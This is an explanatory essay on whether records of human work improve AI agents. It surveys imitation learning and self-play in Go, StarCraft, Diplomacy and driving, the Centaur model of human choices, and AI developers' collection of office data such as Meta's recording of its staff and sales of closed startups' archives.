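Explanations were important in the harder tasks. In one, the winning object differed from all the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the expert's choices couldn't show which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some copies to also predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others to predict explanations that mentioned texture. When the features no longer singled out the same object, each copy chose by the feature in its explanations. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, was given four worked examples of a strategy of experimenting. It could apply the strategy to a feature that had never been the right one in those examples, but only if they included explanations or reasoning.

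That is encouraging for companies that ask staff to think aloud, but the copies followed whichever explanation they had learned to predict. If people invent plausible reasons for their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, a copy may learn to act on the invented reasons.

These findings favour process records that contain experiments, such as a recording of an engineer rerunning a test and reading the result, over records that contain none, such as the repaired program. But scientific articles and descriptions of debugging contain experiments too, and language models have already been trained on many of them. The games in the study were very small compared with any real workplace, and the researchers expected models that can practise to develop more robust strategies than models that only watch.

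### Ten million human choices

The largest attempt to copy human decisions in general comes from psychology. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the choices, and called it Centaur.

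The transcripts are unusually good for training a model to copy people's decisions, because they contain nearly everything the experimenters showed each participant. No decision depended on an unrecorded phone call, and most sessions involve repeated choices among a few options.

On people who weren't in its training data, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent. The original Llama's was 0.58, or about 56 per cent, and the average for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments was 0.56. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama did in experiments it wasn't trained on, including one on logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

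Critics dispute what this shows. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions, or replacing them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's answers better than the psychologists' models did, so it must have relied partly on patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Its predictions were worse without the proper instructions, so it also made some use of them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) objects that the model behaves in highly implausible ways when given absurd instructions, and that predicting behavior doesn't explain it, though this second objection matters to psychologists and not to an employer.

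*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur acting on its own, and the results should worry an employer more. Predicting a person's next choice is easier than making a series of choices, because the model works from the person's actual earlier choices, even when it predicted them wrongly. In one of the paper's tasks, one option pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 turns the two swap. A rule that repeats the last choice will predict a sensible player correctly on most turns, but if it plays by itself, it may never switch options.

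The choices in this task came from a simple learning program rather than from people. Centaur predicted them better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs it never switched. This behavior looks a lot like that of the deluded model with its slot machines, or of a copy that has learned to repeat its previous action, but Namazova and colleagues did not test either explanation.

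Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, with better results. In a task with two options, it averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues disagree, because in their runs of the same task Centaur did not explore more when it had more turns left, whereas people do.

There is little sign that learning to predict human choices made Centaur choose better. It did about as well as Llama on general tests of ability, and better on some, so the training did no obvious harm. None of the tests measured whether Centaur could do a job.

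A model can in principle outdo the people it copies if their mistakes are random. Suppose 70 people out of 100 answer a question correctly and the other 30 make different mistakes. A model that gives answers in the same proportions will be right 70 per cent of the time, but one that always gives the most common answer will be right every time. If 70 of the 100 share the same mistaken belief, however, the model that gives the most common answer will always be wrong.

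A model that always takes the most common action also misses the decisions that people make rarely but for good reason. In the release example, it would never cancel. A model trained only on choices can't tell a mistake from a response to a phone call, because both look like unusual actions with no visible reason. A record of what happened afterwards might help distinguish them, but then the model is learning from results as well as from people.

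## What did human records contribute in games and driving?

Success is easier to judge in games and driving than in office work, where there is often no agreed way to tell whether a decision was right. A player wins or loses, and a car either gets down the street or hits something. Websites and car sensors have also recorded millions of human decisions in these two fields. Researchers have therefore been able to compare systems that copied people with systems that practised and, in a few cases, with systems that never saw a human record.

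### Go: human games saved a few hours

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. To build its Go program, AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network estimated who would win from a given position, and AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

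Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was given only the rules and began by playing at random. Before each move it searched ahead, which usually found a better move than its network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to better match the search's moves and predict the winner, so the next search started from better guesses. After 72 hours and about 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

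That score exaggerates the case against human records, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design were each worth about 600 Elo points, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and network design, though it also used human games and some hand-chosen inputs. Master beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days.

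Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's only to copy human moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and always predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. They estimate that training without human games takes only a few hours longer.

This was possible because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows each move, so a computer can simulate millions of games without error, and every game has a clear winner. Self-play also produced a useful score from the first game, since one player wins even when both are very weak. An agent that can't yet close a company's accounts has no equally weak opponent to beat, so it can't get its first success this way.

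### StarCraft: a start, and then a guide

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time while seeing only part of the map. An agent faces about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, over thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent that first learned to copy 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. The researchers then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players.

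AlphaStar ranked above 84 per cent of players after learning only to copy human play, which is impressive for copying alone. Reinforcement learning for 44 days, against a league of other versions of the program, then raised it above 99.8 per cent of players.

Human games remained part of this training. AlphaStar lost points for moving too far from the copy's behaviour, and in some games it earned points for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which someone had put up their first 20 buildings and units. In smaller training runs on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data was worth:

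| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Copying only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the copy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the copy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Free practice starting from the copy added only 84 points to copying alone. The penalty added another 380, probably because good strategies in StarCraft take a long time to produce results. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first whenever it builds aircraft, so practice teaches it to stop building them. The human games kept it trying strategies that people had already found to work.

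These runs were short, and the agent without human data might have improved with far more practice. People can also supply the missing guidance through rewards. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a video game of similar difficulty, used no human games, but its designers drew on their knowledge of the game to write its rewards by hand. It beat a professional team, although under somewhat simplified rules.

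### Diplomacy: playing well with the wrong people

Diplomacy is the closest tested case to meetings and negotiation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players rarely get far without allies. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, the players share the points. The average score is always one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

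Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network to copy more than 150,000 human games and then let it practise against itself. Later researchers noted that this practice made the agent stronger among agents that had learned by self-play, but weaker among agents that imitated people.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA won 87 per cent of the points in 26 games against leading human players. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so a huge number of options doesn't by itself make human records necessary.

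With seven players, the results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one move ahead. The "human-start agent" began with human games and then practised in much the same way as DORA.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
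| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run is alone |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well when surrounded by copies of itself and worse than average when surrounded by agents that played like people. Even two DORAs from separate training runs did badly together. The cause seems to be that agents that have practised together share conventions that an outsider doesn't. For example, two allies who want to attack a third player must settle which of them attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works if both expect it, but a support order counts only if it exactly matches the attack.

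In a balanced game between two players with opposed interests, enough self-play leads to a strategy that won't lose on average, however the opponent plays. Self-play offers no such guarantee when a player needs allies, even with unlimited computing power. During practice, Bakhtin and colleagues never updated the part of the human-start agent that suggested moves, so it kept choosing among moves that people might make. This is partly why it did much better among human-like players.

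#### Anchoring practice to human play

The next agent, Diplodocus, made this compromise adjustable. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model to copy people. During practice, each simulated player then tried to maximise

expected score − λ × distance from the copy

The distance (technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the player's probabilities for each move with the copy's. The best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to

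τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would make the move and Q(a) is the score it should lead to. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B should score 5 percentage points more. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses B about 15 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B about 94 per cent of the time. A player of this kind follows human habit when little depends on the choice and drops it when it becomes expensive.

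Diplodocus modelled the other players as having a range of values of λ and used a low value itself, so it predicted fairly human behaviour from others and searched for the strongest reply. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, the better of two versions averaged 27 per cent and ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But three expert players, who didn't know which agent was which, all chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

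#### Adding conversation

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes records of 125,261 games from a website. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all.

Simply copying these players would have made the agent gullible. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad you agreed to move your unit out of Paris. People in the records write this only after an agreement, so an agent that imitates them may move out of Paris even though it never agreed to and the move is a blunder.

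Cicero therefore used separate parts for planning and talking. It used the board and its conversations to predict what every player would do, with the same kind of anchored planning as Diplodocus. It then chose a move for itself and a move it wanted from the player it was talking to, and a language model turned both moves into a message. Filters removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

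To train the language model, the researchers needed to know what players were planning when they wrote each message, but those plans were hidden. A player's eventual move was a poor guide, since players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model, on conversations that appeared honest, to infer each plan from what the players had said up to that point. On a small test, the inferred plans matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method. People's intentions can therefore sometimes be recovered from records, although this case was favourable because every plan was a set of legal moves and the website had recorded the moves that followed.

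The plans improved the messages. Experts judged 21 per cent of messages to be of high quality when the language model had only the conversation, 29 per cent when it also had the state of the game, and 37 per cent when it had the plan too. The model's perplexity on human messages fell only slightly, from 8.02 to 7.70, so how well it predicted human messages was again a poor measure of quality.

Cicero learned to talk to allies from people's messages. Its practice games contained only moves, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. In 40 online games its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

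Some of Cicero's success came from tactics. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero didn't account for how a message might affect a relationship beyond the current turn. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but finds that it hasn't mastered communication and persuasion.

Language models can now play Diplomacy without any of this preparation. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary models a written description of the game and found that one with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish full games, while larger models played better. The models could negotiate without first studying millions of Diplomacy messages, presumably because pretraining had taught them how people make and discuss agreements. The games don't establish how well these models would do among experienced people.

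### Driving: from human drivers to driverless miles

In driving, mistakes can cause serious harm and no simulator is perfect. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, on up to 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth. Other software had already identified the cars, lanes and traffic lights, so the network only had to decide where to go.

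A network that purely copied the drivers could stop at red lights and follow a lane in simulation. But when a car was parked at the side of a narrow street, the network hit the car in about half of 20 trials and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 trials, the researchers started the network away from the centre of its lane and at an angle, and it never recovered. The recordings hardly showed how to recover, which is the compounding-error problem again.

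Bansal and colleagues then created examples of the missing mistakes. They took recorded drives, shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the driver had gone. They also penalised collisions and leaving the road, and ignored the human example in a random half of cases. The final network recovered in all 20 trials and hit the parked car in only 10 per cent of the trials that had one. Yet the network trained only to imitate drivers was better at predicting where they would go, just as the network that copied Go players predicted their moves better than the network that beat it.

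In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to drive by combining imitation of human drivers with practice. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces. During practice, a simple reward deducted points when the network came within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. On the most difficult scenarios, it crashed or left the road 38 per cent less often than a network that only copied. It also had 40 per cent fewer failures than one that only practised, which swerved and accelerated abruptly. The reward didn't measure how normally the network drove, so the network had to learn normal driving from the human data.

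When trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of examples, the network that learned purely by copying human drivers became much worse, while the one that combined copying with practice held up well. Practice can therefore make up for some missing human data. But the other cars in this simulation repeated their recorded movements, so they would drive on even if the network braked.

More driving data still helps. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, found that larger models trained with more computing power predicted traffic better and drove better in simulation. The best use of extra computing power is to increase the model's size 1.5 times as fast as the dataset's. ChauffeurNet therefore failed partly because it was a small early network, though the scaling results don't show that copying alone would eventually be safe enough.

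Waymo no longer depends mainly on people's driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Its driving system is trained in simulation, where another model, the Critic, scores it. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the system on them, and tests the result before using it on the road.

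Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects simulations that only replay recordings, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. Simulated drivers have to react as people would, so building them requires some evidence of how people drive. But Waymo's cars can collect that evidence by recording the people around them while driving themselves. General pretraining also helps: Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, and Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that draws on broad knowledge of the world as well as the company's own road data.

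Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes a sceptic who asks where the ground truth is when AI generates the practice world. Waymo answers with its safety record, which was then ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. It also says no amount of simulation or human driving can replace driverless experience. Waymo has an interest in believing this, since it has more of that experience than almost anyone, but recordings of human drivers can't contain the mistakes its own cars make.

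### Which of these does office work resemble?

As a rough rule for most of these cases, human records give a system a start, practice takes it further when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, and human data stays necessary where success depends on other people's conventions. StarCraft fits this rule poorly, because it has an exact simulator, a clear score and no need for allies, yet removing human data from the practice stage made AlphaStar much weaker. Human records can also be valuable where good strategies are very hard to find by chance. Go is an exception too, since AlphaGo Zero didn't need human records even to start.

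Fixing a bug that has a reliable test is the office task most like Go, except that there is no evenly matched opponent to guarantee some early wins.

Building a financial model is more like StarCraft, because it takes a long series of choices that produce a good result only in combination. Training on recordings of an analyst might keep an agent from abandoning a sensible approach too early. Recordings are probably less necessary here than in StarCraft, though, because AlphaStar's network had to learn the game from nothing, while a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about finance.

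Meetings and negotiations resemble Diplomacy, where the case for human data is strongest. If a company trained its agents only with one another, they might coordinate well with each other but be as hard for its staff to work with as DORA was. The training data has to show how people respond to each other, but this doesn't always require recording the particular job, and ordinary text may already contain much of what is needed. Real meetings are also harder than the game. Cicero had every message it exchanged, a fixed list of legal moves and a score within hours, while colleagues may take years to find out whether an agreement was wise. If agents eventually replaced most of the people in a firm's meetings, human conventions would matter less there.

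Customer support has more in common with driving than with games, because most cases are routine, a few are unusual and have serious consequences if mishandled, and the customer reacts to what the AI agent does. A company could begin with recordings of its staff, as Waymo did with human drivers, and rely on them less as its agents handled more cases. The recordings would matter most before the company trusted an agent to work alone. After that, the agent's own logs would soon be larger than the recordings and would include the agent's own mistakes.

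## Have recordings of office work improved AI agents?

AI developers and their suppliers now acquire many kinds of office records, from employees' keystrokes to the email archives of failed startups. There is little public evidence on whether these records have made agents better at office work. The clearest evidence comes from videos of people playing games or demonstrating software, which have helped models learn to operate a computer. That skill is useful, but it is only a small part of what people hope to get from records of how people work.

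The main collections differ in whether they hold artefacts or process, and in what a developer can do with them.

| Collection | What it holds | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's recordings of its staff | Process: clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots | Training a model to copy people directly |
| Archives of closed startups | Both: code and documents, but also messages and task lists | Filling RL environments with realistic material, and possibly direct training |
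| Past work from OpenAI's contractors | Artefacts, each with the request that led to it | Testing models |
| Financial models built for OpenAI | Artefacts with instructions, and perhaps a reviewer's corrections | Training, by a method OpenAI hasn't described |
| Logs of coding assistants | Process: requests, proposed changes and the programmer's response | Direct training, or tasks for an RL environment |

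### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told employees in the United States that it would record their work to train its models. Its Model Capability Initiative logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots in approved programs and websites on work computers. According to an internal memo described in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), Meta's models struggled with basic actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and staff could help just by doing their daily work. Teaching models these actions is a much narrower aim than teaching them how people make decisions.

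Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports how Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered employees' objections to being tracked. When one asked how to opt out, he replied that nobody could on a work laptop. He suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work, because Gmail was among the apps approved for tracking. He also said the project had passed a privacy review. Meta promised to protect sensitive content and not to use the data in performance reviews. It left out its staff in Europe because privacy law and worker protections there prevent this kind of tracking.

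In the same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In his memo, Bosworth looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Some employees feared they were helping to train their replacements, and others worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. More than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

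As a concession, Meta began in June to let staff pause the recording for half an hour at a time or request a permanent exclusion. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for exclusion. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme to staff by arguing that models improve through exposure to skilled people at work.

Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could read the collected data. Quartz (2026) reports that it included private conversations, transcriptions, performance data and, by one employee's account, personal tax and medical records. Meta paused the programme on 22 June. The company said it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security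 fears* (2026) attributes the exposure to incorrect permission settings, not an outside attack. Employees had already heard in May that the programme collected more than Meta had told them and stored it unencrypted.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme resumed, but it hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings. The most direct attempt to record office work at a large company ran for about two months and has no known result.

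Making the programme optional would answer the main objection in the United States, though perhaps not in Europe, where an employee's consent may not legally count as freely given. But people who handle contracts, salaries or complaints have the most reason to opt out, so a model would be trained on less of the work that depends most on judgement.

### Archives from companies that closed

AI developers buy old messages from companies that have shut down. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups close, arranges the sales. It handled nearly 100 in a year, mostly for between $10,000 and $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* reports that the sales totaled more than $1 million and that archives from health and finance companies fetch especially high prices. If the total was close to $1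 million, the average archive sold for little more than $10,000.

Cielo24, a captioning company, received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of records, according to an excerpt from Forbes in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* (2026). The sale covered its emails, shared files, Slack chats, and tickets from Jira, a program for tracking tasks and faults.

An archive like this may include abandoned plans and decisions that turned out badly, which are scarce in published work. But it won't necessarily show which decisions caused the company to fail, so a model that copied all of them could learn the company's bad habits along with its good ones.

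Instead of training an agent to copy what cielo24's employees did, a developer can load their emails and files into an RL environment and give the agent a task there, such as planning a birthday celebration for a colleague. The archive provides realistic contradictory messages and outdated files for the agent to work through. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells AI developers a mock holding company for agents to practise in, told Forbes that developers need real-world noise to test their models accurately.

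This use partly avoids the problem of hidden information, because the grader can score an agent on what it does with the information it has. But someone still has to decide what counts as a good result, and the problem returns if they treat a manager's past decision as the correct answer.

The people who wrote the messages usually have no say in the sale. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that this is not generic data: "It's identifiable people." heise online adds that a model might reproduce its training data, and that it is unclear whether companies may sell employees' data. SimpleClosure responds that it removes all personally identifiable information but admits that this is technically difficult. When it announced its new sales platform, it was still testing parts of it.

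Removing all identifying details could also make the record less useful for training. The record needs to show, for example, that the person who objected to a plan was the head of security and had raised a similar problem a month earlier. Replacing each name with a consistent pseudonym would preserve these connections but make it easier for a former colleague to work out who was who.

According to *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026), OpenAI considered acquiring data from closed businesses but didn't go ahead because it was concerned about whether anyone could remove the personal information completely.

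### Experts' work, old and new

OpenAI has instead asked contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to describe tasks from their past or present jobs and upload the files they produced, such as spreadsheets, slides and code repositories. Each submission pairs a request, perhaps from a manager, with the work the contractor delivered. Contractors may also invent realistic workplace examples.

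The purpose of collecting this work is to "measure how well AI models perform on those tasks" against people, according to the OpenAI document that Abdullahi quotes from WIRED's original report. News coverage sometimes presents it instead as an effort to gather training data. A request and a good answer would also be a convenient starting point for a reinforcement learning task, but that report contains no evidence that OpenAI used them this way.

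The submissions record little of how the work was done. For example, the programmer who changed the clinic's reminders would submit the request and the finished software, but probably not the study of cancellations that led to the change.

OpenAI tells contractors to remove personal information, confidential data and non-public material such as internal strategy, and it offers a ChatGPT tool to help. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that OpenAI was putting a lot of trust in contractors to judge what is confidential. A contractor may also break an agreement with a former employer by sharing even a cleaned-up file, because the employer usually owns the work. Removing internal strategy is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it also removes some of the most useful information, because a company's strategy is often the reason for a decision.

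OpenAI's Project Mercury avoids most of these problems by paying for new work. In October 2025, OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then separate tests on financial statements and modelling. Each recruit was expected to build about one Excel model a week for a transaction such as a restructuring or a public share offering, and write the accompanying instructions. A reviewer checked the work, and the banker fixed any problems before it went into OpenAI's systems.

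The bankers had to follow their industry's conventions, down to the width of the margins and the italics on percentages. A model can learn these conventions from finished spreadsheets, but it can't learn which assumptions a banker tried first, or which figure looked wrong and made the banker recheck the accounts. The drafts and the reviewer's comments would give OpenAI a useful record of corrections, but it's unclear from El Chmouri's account whether OpenAI keeps them. The final files alone wouldn't fill the gap in coverage that Forethought described.

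The bankers knew what they were contributing to, so consent is less of a problem than with an old archive. They are, however, helping to automate the entry-level work that many of them once did. When asked about the project, OpenAI said it works with a range of experts, whom outside suppliers recruit and pay.

### Coding assistants

Assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot are well placed to record programmers' work because they take part in it. An assistant receives a request, reads some of the code and proposes a change, which the programmer then accepts, edits or rejects. If the assistant also runs the tests, the log can include the result.

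Unlike a recording of a programmer working alone, these logs can show a programmer repairing an assistant's faulty change. DAgger requires this kind of correction, and here no one has to arrange it. The logs can also supply RL tasks, with the request as the task and the project's tests as the grader.

However, acceptance is a noisy signal. A programmer may accept a bad change without reading it, or reject a good one because the plan changed. The log also doesn't record what led the programmer to make the request.

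Companies appear to value this position highly. In April 2026, the rocket company SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it later completed the purchase. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Platformer, counted Cursor's data among its attractions, along with its product and customers. About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies were using Cursor at the time. Their code is among their most valuable secrets, so how much of it an AI developer may train on depends on what each customer has agreed to.

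### How a little recorded data can label a lot of video

Keystroke logs like Meta's are scarce, but the internet has an enormous amount of video showing people using computers. For copying, the difficulty is that a video shows the screen and not the keys that the person pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way around this at OpenAI, using the building and survival game Minecraft:

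1. They paid people to play normally, and recorded the screen together with every keypress and mouse movement. They collected 1,962 hours to train their best labelling model.
2. They used these recordings to train a model that works out which action a player took from the frames before and after it. This is called an inverse dynamics model.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered out unsuitable material, such as clips with the player's face over the game. This left about 70,000 hours.
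4. The inverse dynamics model filled in the missing keypresses and mouse movements.
5. They trained a second model to play by copying these actions, seeing only what had happened up to that point.

The method works because identifying an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If a spreadsheet cell is empty in one frame and contains "48" in a later one, somebody has probably typed 48. Predicting that someone is about to type 48 requires some idea of what they are trying to do. On recordings not used in its training, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6 per cent of keypresses correctly and was even more accurate on mouse actions.

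Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of labelled play, costing around $2,000, would have been enough. Baker and colleagues estimated that recording people for as many hours as the online videos contain would have cost millions of dollars.

Copying alone produced a weak player. The model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, an early tool, per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. Further training on a small amount of closely relevant data, recordings of people building simple houses, raised the model's rate 213-fold, and it began to make wooden and stone tools.

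Reinforcement learning then improved the model much more. Baker and colleagues gave it ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe, which requires collecting a long series of other items first, and rewarded it for each item. The final model had learned from the general videos, then from videos of the early game, and then from about 1.3 million practice games.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Model | People |
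|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A model that practised by trial and error without first being trained on videos of people earned almost no reward. Collecting even one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a player who attacks at random half the time has about one chance in a billion billion of doing that. A model first trained on only the general videos learned to make furnaces but not to smelt iron. As with AlphaStar, the model also needed a penalty during practice for straying too far from human play. Without it, the model lost skills it would need later as it learned to chop trees.

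This is strong evidence that human recordings can make practice possible when a task is too long to solve by chance. However, this model started with no prior training, unlike a modern office agent.

Actions are also easy to infer in Minecraft because the screen shows nearly everything the player knows and the game's rules are always the same. In an office, the method can infer that a worker typed "48", but not that the worker chose 48 hours because a clinic needs two days to refill a slot.

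### From Minecraft to office software

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 55,000 videos, or 10,000 hours, to turn YouTube's many tutorials on Excel and Windows into demonstrations. It kept the 7,377 hours of segments in which a cursor was visible nearly all the time.

The labelling model was trained on data from OpenCUA, whose recording tool captures people's screens along with their mouse and keyboard actions. One part of the model finds when each action happens in a video and identifies its type, such as a click or a scroll. Another part works out the details, such as where the person clicked or what they typed. The model produced about 1.52 million labelled steps from 39,000 videos.

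The videos didn't come with written reasons for each step, so the researchers had GPT-5 write them based on the action, the screen before and after it, and what the presenter said in the surrounding couple of minutes. People recording a tutorial often explain what they are doing, so GPT-5 had more information to work from than Qwen did when it invented reasons for finished programs. But tutorials are unlike ordinary work, because the presenter has usually chosen a task that works and knows the answer before starting.

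Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images, first on the videos and then on recorded human demonstrations. For comparison, they trained another copy on the demonstrations alone.

| Training | Tasks completed (OSWorld-Verified) | Steps correct (AgentNetBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations only | 9.3% | 64.1% |
| Tutorial videos, then recorded demonstrations | 15.8% | 69.3% |

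OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks for an agent to complete on a real desktop, so the improvement is from about 34 tasks to 58. AgentNetBench compares an agent's individual steps with recorded human steps, and some steps have several correct choices. The original model got 38.5 per cent of those steps right, so the demonstrations account for most of the improvement on that test and the videos for the last five points.

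The comparison probably overstates what the videos contributed. The copy trained on them received about 26 billion extra tokens, more than three times as many as the demonstrations provided, and those tokens included explanations written by GPT-5, a far more capable model. Some of the improvement on OSWorld-Verified also seems to come from giving the finished agent more computation during the test. A fairer comparison would train the second copy on an equal amount of other material about using software, also with explanations by GPT-5.

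Even so, the experiment supports the modest claim that process records help. It also weakens one argument for collecting private recordings. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI laboratory, said in 2024 that no pool of really valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere". But YouTube had many tutorials on the skills that Meta's memo mentioned, such as using menus. A company would still need to record some people's keystrokes, with their permission, to train a labelling model. If office programs are similar to Minecraft, a few hundred hours from paid volunteers might be enough.

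These scores are for a small model from 2025, which started at only 4.5 per cent on the original version of OSWorld. They don't show how well the leading agents can use a computer now. They also don't show how much those agents would gain from the same videos, because a model that can already use menus has less to learn from watching somebody open one.

### Are clicks the right thing to copy?

People do computer work with a mouse and a screen, but software can often do the same work without either. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares how 48 freelancers and four AI agents did 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers estimate that these kinds of work are relevant to 287 occupations in the United States. They hired three freelancers with suitable experience for each task and recorded their screens, clicks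 and keystrokes.

The raw recordings were hard to interpret. They averaged 5,831 actions each, or 981 after the researchers combined consecutive keypresses and scrolls. An agent took about 34 steps for the same kind of task, partly because it can enter a whole file in one step. The researchers used a language model to divide each recording into meaningful steps, such as "apply formatting to data sheet", to make the recordings comparable with the agent's work.

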